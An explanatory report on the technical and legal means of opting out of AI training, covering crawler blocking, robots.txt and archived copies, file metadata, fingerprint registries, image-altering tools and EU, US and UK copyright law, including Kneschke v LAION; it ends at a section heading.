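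For this to work, the provider has to recognise the bot. A bot normally gives its name in a line called the user agent, but any program can put any name there, so providers also check where requests come from. OpenAI publishes the internet addresses its crawlers use, and Kim and colleagues found that 99.76% of the traffic under the name GPTBot came from Microsoft's network. A visitor claiming to be GPTBot from somewhere else is probably an impostor. The researchers found signs of impostors using the names of 18 well-known bots, but only in small numbers. For example, 33 of 9,103 requests in Googlebot's name came from suspicious networks. Duke already filtered out many impostors, so other sites probably see more. Behaviour, such as the speed of requests, gives further clues.

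Since July 2026, Cloudflare's customers have been able to set separate rules for search, training and "agent" traffic, according to PPC Land. The agent category includes ChatGPT-User, so customers can block fetchers whose operators have declined to follow robots.txt. For domains that join from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare blocks training and agent bots by default, but only on pages that display advertising. The owner of an artist's portfolio or community archive without advertisements has to change the settings to block these bots.

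Blocking can also reduce a site's traffic. Under the September rules, a crawler that serves several purposes has to satisfy the strictest rule that applies to any of them. Cloudflare named Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot as crawlers it would block for customers who block training, unless those customers had opted out of the change. An illustrator who blocked training this way could disappear from Google's search results. Google-Extended lets site owners avoid this. PPC Land cites a study by Rutgers and Wharton researchers in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

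Cloudflare expects its size to make crawler operators comply. More than a fifth of web domains use its network, and a company whose bot loses its "verified" status there loses easy access to all of them. This gives well-known companies a reason to identify their bots honestly, but it doesn't affect scrapers that never identified themselves. Akamai (2025), another network provider that sells bot protection, reports that undeclared scrapers produce nearly three times as much traffic as AI bots, and that demand moves to them when sites block the AI bots. Blocking may therefore shift some copying to programs that are harder to recognise. Many sites fail to stop even simple bots. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reports that 65.3% of 21,491 sites let through all ten of the automated visitors that DataDome sent.

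No provider can do much to stop human visitors from copying material, because someone who opens a page in a browser and saves a picture looks like any other reader. Like robots.txt, a block doesn't cover copies posted elsewhere. Network blocking works best for material that exists on only one site and that readers don't want to pass on, so it suits a members' archive better than a popular illustrator's work.

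### An archived page

A robots.txt rule affects only new requests. Suppose a small religious community publishes its prayers, with a commentary, on its website. In 2019 CCBot visits, finds no rule against it in robots.txt, and copies the page into Common Crawl's archive. In 2023 the community learns about AI training and disallows CCBot, GPTBot and every other AI crawler it can find. CCBot stops copying the site, but the 2019 archive still contains the prayers, and in 2026 a developer downloads it and trains a language model on it.

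The developer's software collects the page from Common Crawl, not from the community's server, so it never reads the 2023 rule. Nobody has disobeyed robots.txt, which governs only what a crawler may fetch when it visits and cannot recall copies made earlier. Some developers voluntarily check each site's current robots.txt before using an old copy. This check fails if the community has since closed its website, because the protocol treats a missing file as meaning there are no restrictions.

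Site owners often object to a crawler long after it has started copying pages. Cui and colleagues traced the robots.txt files of several hundred popular sites from January 2023 to April 2025. Among those that added a rule for GPTBot in that period, the median site did so 27 days after OpenAI announced the name. For an Anthropic crawler that the company had not documented, the median was 209 days. For CCBot it was 5,251 days, more than 14 years after the crawler first appeared. It had been copying pages throughout that time, but few owners had reason to care about Common Crawl before language models made its archive valuable.

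The community could ask Common Crawl to take the prayers out of its archive, but even deleting every copy there would not affect copies other people had already downloaded or anything they had built from them. FineWeb, a widely used training dataset, is built from CCBot's copies. Cui and colleagues searched it for 108 sites whose terms of use forbid AI training and found 197,151 pages from 75 of them. Old copies only partly explain this. Many of the owners had put the ban in their terms of use, which crawlers do not read, and left it out of robots.txt. Of 98 such sites, 18 gave every AI crawler full access.

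Chatbot companies also hold copies, or get them from search engines. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put unique pieces of text on websites so that they could recognise their own content in a chatbot's answer. They then took sites offline or added a restrictive robots.txt. Of the 18 chatbots whose crawlers they could identify, 12 kept returning the content in both cases.

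A model can also keep a text in its weights. Cui and colleagues selected sentences from sites that now disallow the crawlers of several large developers, keeping only those that a Google search found almost nowhere else. They gave each model one sentence and asked for the next. Out of 1,796 attempts, Gemini 1.0 Pro came very close to the original 112 times, Claude 3 Haiku 95 times and GPT-4o mini 65 times.

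Cui and colleagues present this as possible evidence that developers ignored robots.txt, but the dates suggest a different explanation for most of it. The sentences given to these three models were all published before 10 May 2023. OpenAI announced GPTBot that August and Google introduced Google-Extended in September, so the developers could have collected the sentences before anyone could write a rule under those names. The number of matches is also uncertain, because the prompt for these models listed the words of the missing sentence, and a capable model could sometimes put them in the right order without having seen the original. The researchers checked their method for false alarms and found none, but they ran that check on an open model with a different procedure.

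### Datasets that contain only links

When an image dataset lists only links, each new user has to download the pictures again, which should give people who object after the dataset was compiled another chance to refuse. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined how this works in practice for CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image links and captions that its makers extracted from Common Crawl's archive. By July 2025 people had downloaded CommonPool more than two million times.

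Lee and colleagues took the 50 largest sources in an English-language sample and read the robots.txt of each server that stored the pictures. Files that named CCBot covered 353,324 pictures and banned it entirely for 88.8% of them. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, so the researchers suspect that the owners added the rules after it had archived the pages. That is plausible, but the link to a picture may come from a page on another site, which CCBot could have read without ever visiting the server that stores the picture. The rules against GPTBot are firmer evidence that owners added restrictions after their pictures were collected. They covered 578,498 pictures, with a full ban for 93.1% of them, and nobody could have written them before August 2023, when CommonPool was already public.

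Bans on CCBot or GPTBot do not stop someone from downloading CommonPool, because the download tool does not use those names. The robots.txt rules for all crawlers, marked with an asterisk, would apply to it, but among the pictures whose servers had such rules, only 3.9% were under a complete ban. Few site owners want a complete ban, since it would also shut out search engines.

Deleting or moving a picture is more effective, because the link to it then stops working. When Lee and colleagues tried the 6.3 million links in the sample, about 4.8 million still produced an image. Anyone who downloaded the other pictures while their links worked still has copies.

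A developer who wanted to respect image owners' wishes would have trouble finding them out. About 60% of the pictures from the 50 largest sources came from services whose terms prohibit scraping, but many of these services only store files for other people. CommonPool records the address of each image file but not of the page that displayed it. If an illustrator stores her pictures on Amazon's servers, a developer can look up Amazon's terms, but the link does not lead to the portfolio page where she wrote that she does not want AI trained on her work.

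## Registries, metadata and fingerprints that follow a work

Some techniques attach an opt-out to the work instead of the website, so that it still applies when, for example, a blogger reposts a drawing. The objector can record the opt-out in the file's metadata or in a registry that developers consult. A registry can recognise copies by a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from the content.

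### Metadata inside the file

Image files have metadata fields for text that viewers don't normally see, such as the photographer's name. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, maintains a widely used set of these fields, one of which records whether the owner permits data mining. The photographer sets it in an editing program by choosing from a fixed list, which includes a ban on all AI training and a narrower ban on training generative AI. A developer's software can easily read the field once it has downloaded the file. IPTC does this with the program ExifTool for every image it fetches for its survey of news publishers, *AI preferences and opt-out signals*.

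A newer method adds a signature. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, designed the manifest, a signed record inside the file of where the file came from and how people have edited it. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) wrote a statement about AI training that creators can include in the manifest. In simplified form it might look like this:

```
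cawg.training-mining
    cawg.ai_generative_training: notAllowed
    cawg.ai_training: notAllowed
    cawg.data_mining: allowed
```

The manifest also holds a code computed from the file, and the signature covers both this code and the training statement. If somebody changes "notAllowed" to "allowed", the signature no longer matches, and a developer who checks it will notice. The developer also has to read the values because, as IPTC points out, the same statement can be used to permit training.

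The signature does not stop anyone from deleting the whole manifest. Once it is deleted, the file looks like one that never had a manifest. Deletion usually involves no ill intent, since many websites discard metadata when they resize an uploaded picture, and a screenshot never contains it. McCarthy (2026), in *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference*, describes the loss of metadata as routine when files circulate online. Developers can also lose metadata if they shrink pictures for training before reading it.

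Adding an opt-out to a file's metadata, like adding a rule to robots.txt, doesn't affect copies that already exist. If an illustrator later wants to permit some uses, the copies she has already sent out still carry the old refusal. Metadata also can't prevent the first copy, because software has to fetch the file to read its metadata.

Technology companies are unenthusiastic about the method. Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, calls the CAWG protocol entirely unworkable and finds none of the seven opt-out solutions then under discussion fit for purpose. The industry has an interest in that conclusion, but independent evidence supports part of it. A study for the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) found that copyright metadata is often incomplete, inconsistent or inaccessible, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The EUIPO's Metadata Mapping Study*. IPTC now recommends thirteen different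 opt-out techniques to publishers, which suggests that it expects no single one to be enough.

### Registries of works and people

A registry stores the opt-out in a database instead of in the file. Each entry pairs an identifier for a work or person with a preference. Before training, the developer's software looks up every item in the corpus and drops those with an opt-out. Altering a copy of the work doesn't remove the entry, and the objector can change it in one place. But the opt-out works only if the identifier matches the copies in the corpus and the developer checks the registry.

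Spawning, the company behind ai.txt, set up the best-known registry for artists. In September 2022 it opened *Have I Been Trained*, a website for searching LAION-5B, the collection of more than five billion image links and captions from which Stability AI drew training data for Stable Diffusion. Artists who found their pictures there could add them to Spawning's Do Not Train registry. That December, Stability AI said it would leave those pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. By March 2023 Spawning counted about 80 million opted-out pictures. Hugging Face also worked with Spawning to show, on the pages of some image datasets, how many of the links had an opt-out.

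The registry identified pictures by their web addresses, so an opt-out for a picture on an artist's portfolio did not cover the same picture on a fan's blog. When the registry opened, Spawning did not check whether the person marking a picture owned it. Compliance was voluntary for Stability AI, and the company did not publish a list of the pictures it used for Stable Diffusion 3, so outsiders could not verify that it had honored the opt-outs. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry federation, still includes the registry in its review of opt-out tools, but says that, to its knowledge, all of the tools are used very little.

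In May 2024 OpenAI announced plans for its own registry, Media Manager, where creators could tell the company which works they owned and whether it could train on them. OpenAI said it would develop machine learning to recognise copyrighted text, images, audio and video across many sources, which would have allowed an opt-out to cover copies of a work at other addresses. The tool would have applied only to OpenAI, which aimed to have it in place by 2025 but missed that date.

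The Human Consent Registry lists people as well as works. The actress Cate Blanchett launched it at the European Parliament in June 2026 with the Human Consent Foundation, a non-profit that she had co-founded earlier that year as RSL Media. Anyone can use it for free to set terms for AI use of their name, face and voice, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool*. According to the foundation's home page, *Protect Human Creativity*, people first verify their identity and then choose one of three settings for their identity and their creative works: allowed, allowed with terms, or prohibited. The terms can include permission, credit, payment or limits on use. The registry then translates these choices into a form that software can read.

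In the last step, AI systems are supposed to check the registry before they use anything in it. The foundation's home page lists twelve supporters, including Meryl Streep, Tom Hanks, the talent agency CAA and the Music Artists Coalition, but no AI company. The registry records refusals but does not enforce them until developers agree to consult it.

People are also harder to match than works. A developer can search a corpus for a name, but many people share names, and most photographs carry no name. To find a registered person in uncaptioned photographs, software would have to measure the face of everyone in them, which some objectors want to avoid.

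### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is an identifier computed from the work itself. The simplest kind is an exact hash, a code that changes completely if a single pixel changes. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, but the hash cannot be used to match a picture to a copy saved at lower quality. To catch such copies, software computes a code that stays similar when the picture does.

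Suppose a program shrinks a photograph to eight grey squares with these brightness values:

200, 180, 90, 60, 150, 140, 40, 30

Half of the values lie above 115 and half below. The program writes 1 for each value above that midpoint and 0 for each value below it, which gives 11001100. Somebody else brightens and compresses the photograph, and the eight values become

216, 194, 106, 77, 163, 156, 56, 44

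Every number has changed, but the midpoint has moved up to 131 and the code is still 11001100. A cropped copy might give 11001000, which differs in one position. The developer decides how many positions can differ before two pictures are treated as different.

The International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an ISO standard since 2024, builds on this idea with much longer codes, calculated from broad patterns of light and dark. According to Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, one layer of the code describes any title and other metadata, another is a fingerprint of the content, and a third captures similarity of meaning. The remaining layers cover the file's raw data and check whether two files are identical. A developer can therefore tell an exact copy from a picture that only resembles the registered one, and treat the two differently.

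Anyone with the file can compute its ISCC, and free software does so inside a web browser without uploading the file. A community with restricted recordings could therefore register an opt-out without giving the recordings to the registry. The ISCC also makes databases easier to combine. Common Crawl's *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs* explains that database operators can share an identifier computed from the work without first agreeing on who issues the numbers.

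Wolters Kluwer's article, which compares the fingerprint to DNA, is partly right that copying or reformatting cannot remove or alter it. A fingerprint cannot be stripped out like metadata, but it changes if someone alters the work enough. A heavily cropped image, a collage or a drawn copy may no longer match the original. A prayer quoted in the middle of a long article may not match the registered text of the prayer alone.

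For communities, the most important limit is that a fingerprint identifies one recording, not what it shows. If the visitor who photographed the village ceremony registers the picture at the elders' request, developers can recognise copies of it on other sites. But a photograph taken by another visitor a few metres away has a different code, and the registry will not connect the two. To exclude the ceremony, the village would need the cooperation of everyone who ever photographed it.

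CommonsDB, an EU-funded pilot project, shows that a registry built on the ISCC can operate with millions of entries. Unlike an opt-out registry, it lists works that anyone may use because they are in the public domain or under an open licence. Its suppliers include the Rijksmuseum and the National Gallery of Denmark. In *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, Keller and Posth (2026) count more than 6.6 million declarations. At the project's final conference, Posth, who works for project partner Liccium, showed that a small computer such as a Mac mini could hold a full copy of the registry and answer lookups locally, so developers would not have to send billions of queries to a distant server. The demonstration concerned the speed of lookups, not the accuracy of matches on a training corpus.

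### What matching errors add up to

Small error rates matter when the corpus is large. Suppose a developer has collected 5 billion images, of which 5 million are copies of works registered with an opt-out. The software recognises 90% of those copies, but it also wrongly matches one in every 10,000 unrelated images to a registered work.

| | Images | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of registered works | 5,000,000 | 4,500,000 | 500,000 |
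| Unrelated images | 4,995,000,000 | 499,500 | 4,994,500,500 |

The software misses about half a million registered copies and wrongly removes about half a million unrelated images. These errors harm the objectors more than the developer, who loses only 0.01% of the collection. If an illustrator's best-known picture appears 20 times in the corpus and the software has a 90% chance of recognising each copy independently, the chance that it finds all 20 is about 12% (0.9^20). On average, two copies would remain.

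The developer could catch more copies by accepting more differences between codes. Suppose this raises recognition to 98% but also increases false matches to one in 1,000. Then only 100,000 registered copies remain, but the software also removes almost 5 million unrelated images, about as many as the registered copies it was meant to find.

False matches increase as the registry grows, because each image has more codes to match by accident. If a registry of one million works produces one false match in 10,000 images, a registry of ten million produces roughly one in 1,000 with the same settings. Longer codes or a second check on each match can lower the rate, but they require more computing. Pictures with little detail, such as scans of mostly white pages, produce similar codes, so a collection of old manuscripts could lose more pages to false matches than these averages suggest.

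### The proposal for an EU registry

Rightholders have no central place to record an EU rights reservation. In 2025, the European Commission commissioned a study, with an estimated value of 300,000 euros, of whether the EU should have a registry that identifies individual works. In a reply to the European Parliament, the European Commission (2026) mentioned the limitations of existing protocols and said the study was almost finished. It published the result in July 2026.

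The researchers combined desk research with interviews, a survey and a workshop for interested parties, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. They judged existing opt-out methods "frequently fragmented, unevenly implemented and, in many cases, insufficiently effective in practice". AI developers also complained that the signals they find can contradict each other. The researchers concluded that an EU registry with fingerprints would be useful, especially for works that circulate without metadata, and they singled out the ISCC. The study's methods are suited to finding out what rightholders and developers need, but they do not measure how many copies a fingerprint catches in a real training corpus.

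According to Wolters Kluwer's account of the study, a rightholder would opt out by computing a work's ISCC code, creating a record in the registry and stating the opt-out. A developer who obtained a file would compute its code and check it against the registry. Both sides could automate these steps. Large rightholders could import records in bulk, while an individual artist could fill in a form. Existing identifiers, such as the ISBN for books, would stay in use alongside the ISCC. The study also describes a separate check for website owners, in which a developer would consult a list of excluded sites before crawling.

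The registry would add to existing opt-outs such as robots.txt, embedded metadata and the publishing industries' own systems, not replace them. Common Crawl's engineer describes it as "a meatball on top of the spaghetti". It would not store works, sell licences or decide who owns what.

Leaving ownership disputes to others keeps the registry simple, but it makes false claims a problem. Someone could register another person's photograph, or a folk song that nobody owns. Digital signatures help trace who made a claim, but Bitkom points out that they don't prove the signer owns the work, so claims can be wrong or abusive if there is no procedure for disputes. A registry of free works such as CommonsDB could expose some false claims, because the same code would appear in both registries with contradictory statements.

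Bitkom also considers it risky to require everyone to use the ISCC, because fingerprinting methods are still changing and many are proprietary. The ISCC is an open standard, which answers part of this objection, but better methods may well replace it. A registry that stores only codes, and not works, could not compute the new codes itself, so rightholders would have to submit them.

STM, an association of scholarly publishers, argues in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the system would be expensive to build and maintain, and would not ensure that AI companies comply. Compliance was already a problem for Spawning's opt-out registry, which depended on Stability AI's goodwill. An EU registry could do better if the law required developers to consult it. Whether the law does so will depend partly on which opt-out methods the Commission includes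 in its planned list of recognised protocols.

Preiss (2026) reports in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* that the study recommends a trial before any wider rollout. The proposed registry would have a central search tool, while industry or national bodies would handle registrations. At the CommonsDB conference in September, a Commission official announced a pilot with the EUIPO, which would run the central part. Keller and Posth say the study left open who would govern such a system. They propose many certified registries that exchange records, with a public institution setting the standards, and argue that the people who know the works should keep the records.

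That arrangement could suit a community that wants to control its own archive. In principle, a Māori organisation could run a registry for its recordings, and developers could find the entries through the shared system. But the registry would serve rightholders, so the village elders would still need the photographer to register the picture.

The British government considered a similar "do not train" registry in a consultation that began in December 2024. Respondents objected that individuals and small businesses could not keep up with opting out across many platforms and copies. Pinsent Masons reports that the government has since shelved its plan to permit AI training unless rightholders opt out, and that it is collecting more evidence. A fingerprint registry would make opting out easier because one entry covers many copies, but a photographer with 40,000 pictures would still have to register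 a code for each one.

### Altering the picture

Artists who do not want to rely on developers can alter their pictures before posting them. Researchers at the University of Chicago released two free programs for this, Glaze in 2023 and Nightshade in early 2024. Both make small changes to a picture's pixels that people barely notice but that can greatly shift the numerical descriptions image generators learn from. Glaze is meant to protect an artist's style. It shifts the description of that style, so a model that trains on the artist's realistic portraits may learn something closer to abstract painting. Nightshade shifts the description of the subject. If enough altered pictures of dogs resemble cats to the model, it can start to draw cats when people ask for dogs. This is meant to make it costly to train on pictures without permission.

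Later research found that the protection often does not last. Ordinary processing, such as adding a little noise and then enlarging the picture with an AI tool, can remove much of the effect, and researchers have trained software that detects altered pictures and reverses most of the change. Artists cannot update pictures that others have already copied, so an imitator can wait for a better removal tool. The programs may still deter developers who don't bother to clean their data, and they work without anyone's cooperation. But they don't protect older, unaltered copies, and they don't signal the artist's refusal to developers.

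## Copyright law: reserving works from AI training

A developer can ignore an opt-out in robots.txt or a registry unless a law makes it binding. European Union copyright law can make it binding, because it lets developers copy a work for automated analysis without permission only if the rightholder has not reserved it. Courts disagree about what counts as a valid reservation. The rule also protects an illustrator much better than a village whose ceremony a visitor has photographed, because the visitor usually holds the copyright in the photographs.

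### The exception and the reservation

Copyright lets the rightholder decide who may copy a work, and training a model on a work usually copies it several times. A crawler stores a page, the developer's software cleans the text and stores it again, and the training program loads it into memory. The EU's 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market contains two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of text and data to generate information such as patterns and correlations.

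The general exception, in Article 4, is open to anyone, including companies. If a company's crawler reaches an illustrator's portfolio, the company may copy the pictures for text and data mining, provided it has lawful access to them. It has lawful access if anyone can open the page, but not if it got around a paywall. It may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. The exception does not apply if the illustrator has reserved her rights, which Article 4(3) requires her to do expressly and "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for works online.

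If a copyright holder has reserved her work, the company loses the exception and needs her permission, as it would for any other copying. The reservation restores her existing copyright and does not create a new right, so the rule does little for people who object to the use of material that copyright does not protect.

Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Rightholders cannot reserve their works against this, and a contract term that forbids it has no effect. A university could therefore copy the same portfolio for research even if the illustrator had reserved it. An organisation does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results.

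### The AI Act, the Code of Practice and the list of protocols

Copyright is territorial, so a European court may have little power over copies that a company made in another country. Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's 2024 AI Act therefore requires a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive. According to the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the model was trained.

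The duty took effect in August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Under the preamble, the Commission checks whether a company has a suitable policy and follows it, but does not check individual works. An illustrator who finds her pictures in a training corpus still has to sue under copyright law.

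Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign it. In Measure 1.3, signatories promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt and other machine-readable protocols, such as metadata inside files. These other protocols must either come from a recognised standards body or be state of the art, widely adopted by rightholders and agreed in talks that the EU arranges between rightholders and developers. The promise applies to crawlers that signatories run or have others run for them, but it does not clearly cover developers who download a finished collection such as FineWeb.

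The Commission is drawing up a list of generally agreed protocols and was consulting on it in December 2025, according to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), an analysis by Paul Keller, who also co-edits the IETF's draft vocabulary. Signatories would have to follow the listed protocols and could more safely ignore the rest.

Rightholders want the list to be long, because robots.txt does not reach copies on other people's sites. They can also point to the directive's preamble, which includes a website's terms and conditions among the machine-readable means of reserving rights. On this reading, a short list would wrongly let developers' convenience decide which means are "appropriate".

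Developers respond that an opt-out is useless to everyone if software can't process it. LAION, the German association that compiled the LAION-5B image dataset, told a Hamburg court that a restriction is machine-readable only if software can find it, understand it and classify it correctly. The Code makes agreement harder by asking for wide adoption, since few rightholders will use a protocol that developers don't yet read. The robots.txt token that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI backed in October 2026 may matter more in practice than the Commission's list.

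Open Future worries about who will control opt-out systems. In December 2025 a group supported mainly by American publishers released Really Simple Licensing, a protocol that directs crawlers to a file of licence and payment terms. Keller expects that if proprietary systems like this fill the gap, new intermediaries will use opt-outs to charge for access to the web. That could suit a news publisher, but a religious community that wants nobody to train on its prayers does not want to sell access to them.

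### One photograph: Kneschke v LAION

The photographer Robert Kneschke licensed a picture to a stock photo agency, which showed a preview of it online. According to a German Federal Court of Justice press release, republished in English by the picture agencies' association CEPIC as *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), LAION took the preview's web address and caption from an older American dataset and downloaded the image in the second half of 2021. LAION used software to check whether captions matched their images, discarded poor matches, and published the addresses and captions of the remaining 5.85 billion images, but not the images themselves. Kneschke asked the courts to prohibit the copying.

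The agency had tried to prevent this. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, which quotes its terms, the agency had prohibited visitors since at least January 2021 from using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" for any purpose, including scraping. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the ban also appeared in the website's source code. It was written as an ordinary English sentence in both places.

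The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the suit in September 2024. It applied the research exception because LAION gave the dataset to scientists free of charge, even though companies could use it too. The judges added, without deciding the point, that the agency's ban could well count as a reservation, since language models can process ordinary text.

Kneschke appealed and lost again on 10 December 2025. The higher court's press release, Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht*, gives the general exception as a ground for the decision. The judges reasoned that comparing a picture with its caption is text and data mining because it is an analysis that yields information, so they did not have to decide whether training a generative model is too. They also upheld the research exception, and either exception would have been enough to defeat the claim.

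The appeal court disagreed with the lower court about the reservation. It held that a program must be able to interpret the text, not just read it, so that an automated process leaves the reserved work alone. Kneschke had not shown that software could do this in the second half of 2021. The ban also did not mention text and data mining, so a program would have had to infer that the ban covered it.

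Open Future points out that the ruling depends on the technology of 2021, so the same sentence might be valid against a crawler in 2025. This is awkward for objectors, because whether their refusal counted depends on what developers' software could do on the day of the copying, which they are poorly placed to prove. It also makes plain-language bans weakest against the older copying on which many current models depend.

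Other courts have applied different standards for a valid reservation. In late 2024 the Amsterdam District Court decided *DPG Media v HowardsHome*, a dispute between news publishers and a news monitoring company. The court did not require any particular technical standard, but automated systems had to be able to detect and process the reservation in practice. The publishers' robots.txt files named a few AI crawlers, such as GPTBot, and the court did not accept this as a reservation against HowardsHome. In October 2025 a Danish court was far more lenient, accepting that a scraping ban in terms on a publicly accessible web page could be enough. Neither case concerned AI training.

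To satisfy all of these courts, a reservation would have to be machine-readable, apply to everyone and mention text and data mining. A list of named crawlers in robots.txt doesn't apply to everyone. A general statement such as TDMRep's "tdm-reservation=1" fits the law better.

The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026, as Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026) reported. Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) reported that the judges were then ready to send questions about opt-outs and research to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose answers would bind national courts. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision. If the judges refer the case, they will issue a list of questions that day, and a final answer will take much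 longer.

### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company

The Court of Justice already has a case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, runs a website about Lake Balaton, which reported in July 2023 that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium there. Somebody asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the summary described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which appeared in the article. Like Company sued Google over the chatbot's answers and its training. It relied on a separate right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in the articles. The TDM exception applies to both rights.

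On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court before it decides, recommended that the judges refuse to answer the two questions on training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), he saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and did not consider training an "online use" of a publication. He discussed training anyway for completeness, and concluded that the TDM exception permits it as a rule.

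The Advocate General set two limits, according to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026). Developers need lawful access, so they may not collect material from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites or get around technical protection. They must also respect reservations. He named robots.txt as a common way to make one and expressly included Google-Extended, Google's own opt-out. Even a sentence in the terms of use could be enough if current crawlers reliably understand it, which is closer to the Hamburg Regional Court's remark than to the appeal ruling against Kneschke. He pointed to the summary of training data that the AI Act requires developers to publish as a way to check whether they comply.

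The opinion also examines the trained model separately from the copying before and during training, because a model that itself contains a copy of a work raises a further legal question. A Munich court had already ruled on that question for song lyrics in November 2025. According to the headnotes in the Bavarian law database, Gesetze Bayern (2025), it treated lyrics memorised in a language model as copies and held that the TDM exception covers compiling the corpus but not the training itself. If that view prevailed, developers would need permission in any case, so a songwriter could object to such training without a reservation. The Advocate General's general rule supports the opposite view.

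*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) does not bind the judges, who have only begun to deliberate. His remarks on training carry even less weight because he considers those questions hypothetical. He warns that on such matters he will "sometimes express a provisional view only" and may refine it in later cases.

He regards the chatbot's answers as the real issue. Retrieving an article to answer a question can infringe the publisher's right if Gemini gets around a barrier such as a paywall, or if the answer follows the article's wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. He rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly consent to such use. But he would leave anyone free to repeat the facts. If a community described a ceremony on its website, this right would not stop chatbots from explaining it to strangers in their own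 words, even if the community were a press publisher.

### The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia

American law has no statutory opt-out from AI training. Developers rely on the defence of fair use, under which a court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the market. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use, although one of them did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books. An author's objection is not one of these factors. Authors cannot forbid a fair use, and they can challenge an unfair one without having objected beforehand.

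Publishers have also tried using an American law against breaking technical measures that control access to works. Ziff Davis, which owns several technology news sites, argued that OpenAI had broken this law by ignoring robots.txt. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected the argument, comparing the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which asks people to stay away but does not stop them. A login or network block is more likely to qualify for protection under this law because it does keep visitors out. In Europe, a developer that ignores robots.txt could lose the TDM exception.

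The United Kingdom's copyright exception for text and data mining (TDM) covers only non-commercial research. The government has shelved a plan to add a general exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's. Commercial developers who copy works in Britain therefore still need permission, but they can train in another country. Australia's government ruled out a TDM exception in October 2025, but an opt-out system was under consideration there again in late 2026.

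### What the objectors can reserve

Kaye Beach, who refused a high-resolution licence photograph, could not have used Article 4, because copyright in a photograph belongs to the photographer or the photographer's employer, and nobody owns copyright in the measurements of a face. The village elders have the same problem. The visitor owns the rights in the picture of their ceremony and could even license it to an AI company.

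The illustrator Greg Rutkowski is much better placed because he can reserve the pictures whose rights he still owns, although a publisher may own the rights to commissioned work and decide differently. Copyright protects his pictures but not his style, so a developer who left out all his works could still train on other people's imitations of them.

Copyright in the EU generally ends 70 years after the author's death. A religious community that publishes old prayers with a modern commentary can reserve the commentary but not the prayers, which are in the public domain. Songs that a people has handed down for centuries, often without a known author, are also in the public domain. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, can have rights in its own recordings, separate from any rights in the songs. But if someone else records the same song and permits training on it, Te Hiku cannot object as a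 rightholder. Some legal systems protect traditional knowledge separately, but Article 4 does not.

Researchers are a particular problem for language communities because much of the pressure to record small languages comes from universities, and Article 3 doesn't let rightholders reserve their works against them. Kneschke's case showed how broad the research exception can be, since LAION's dataset counted as research although commercial developers used it too. Those developers still have to rely on Article 4 for the pictures they download themselves, so a reservation would matter at that point, but by then LAION has already given them the pictures' locations.

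Like most opt-outs, a reservation needs no reason, and a religious reason does not strengthen it. A monk who believes machines should not copy a prayer cannot reserve it if it is out of copyright.

An objector with a valid reservation still has to prove that a developer copied the work. Kneschke could do so because LAION publishes its dataset. Even a business with lawyers, Like Company, had no evidence that its articles were in Gemini's corpus. The public summary of training data helps little, because the Commission's template asks large providers to name only the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. An illustrator's portfolio site will rarely be among them. A successful claim may also achieve little. Kneschke sought an injunction over one photograph in a dataset of 5.85 billion entries.

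Reserving and enforcing rights is more practical through an organisation. In July 2026 a Munich court, LG München I (2026), prohibited a company from copying songs to train an AI music generator. Songwriters had transferred their AI rights to the organisation that brought the case, and it had declared a text and data mining reservation in the imprint of its website. A songwriter acting alone would have had to reserve the rights, monitor for copying and sue. Illustrators could organise in the same way, but the village elders have no rights to transfer.

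### The argument for opt-in

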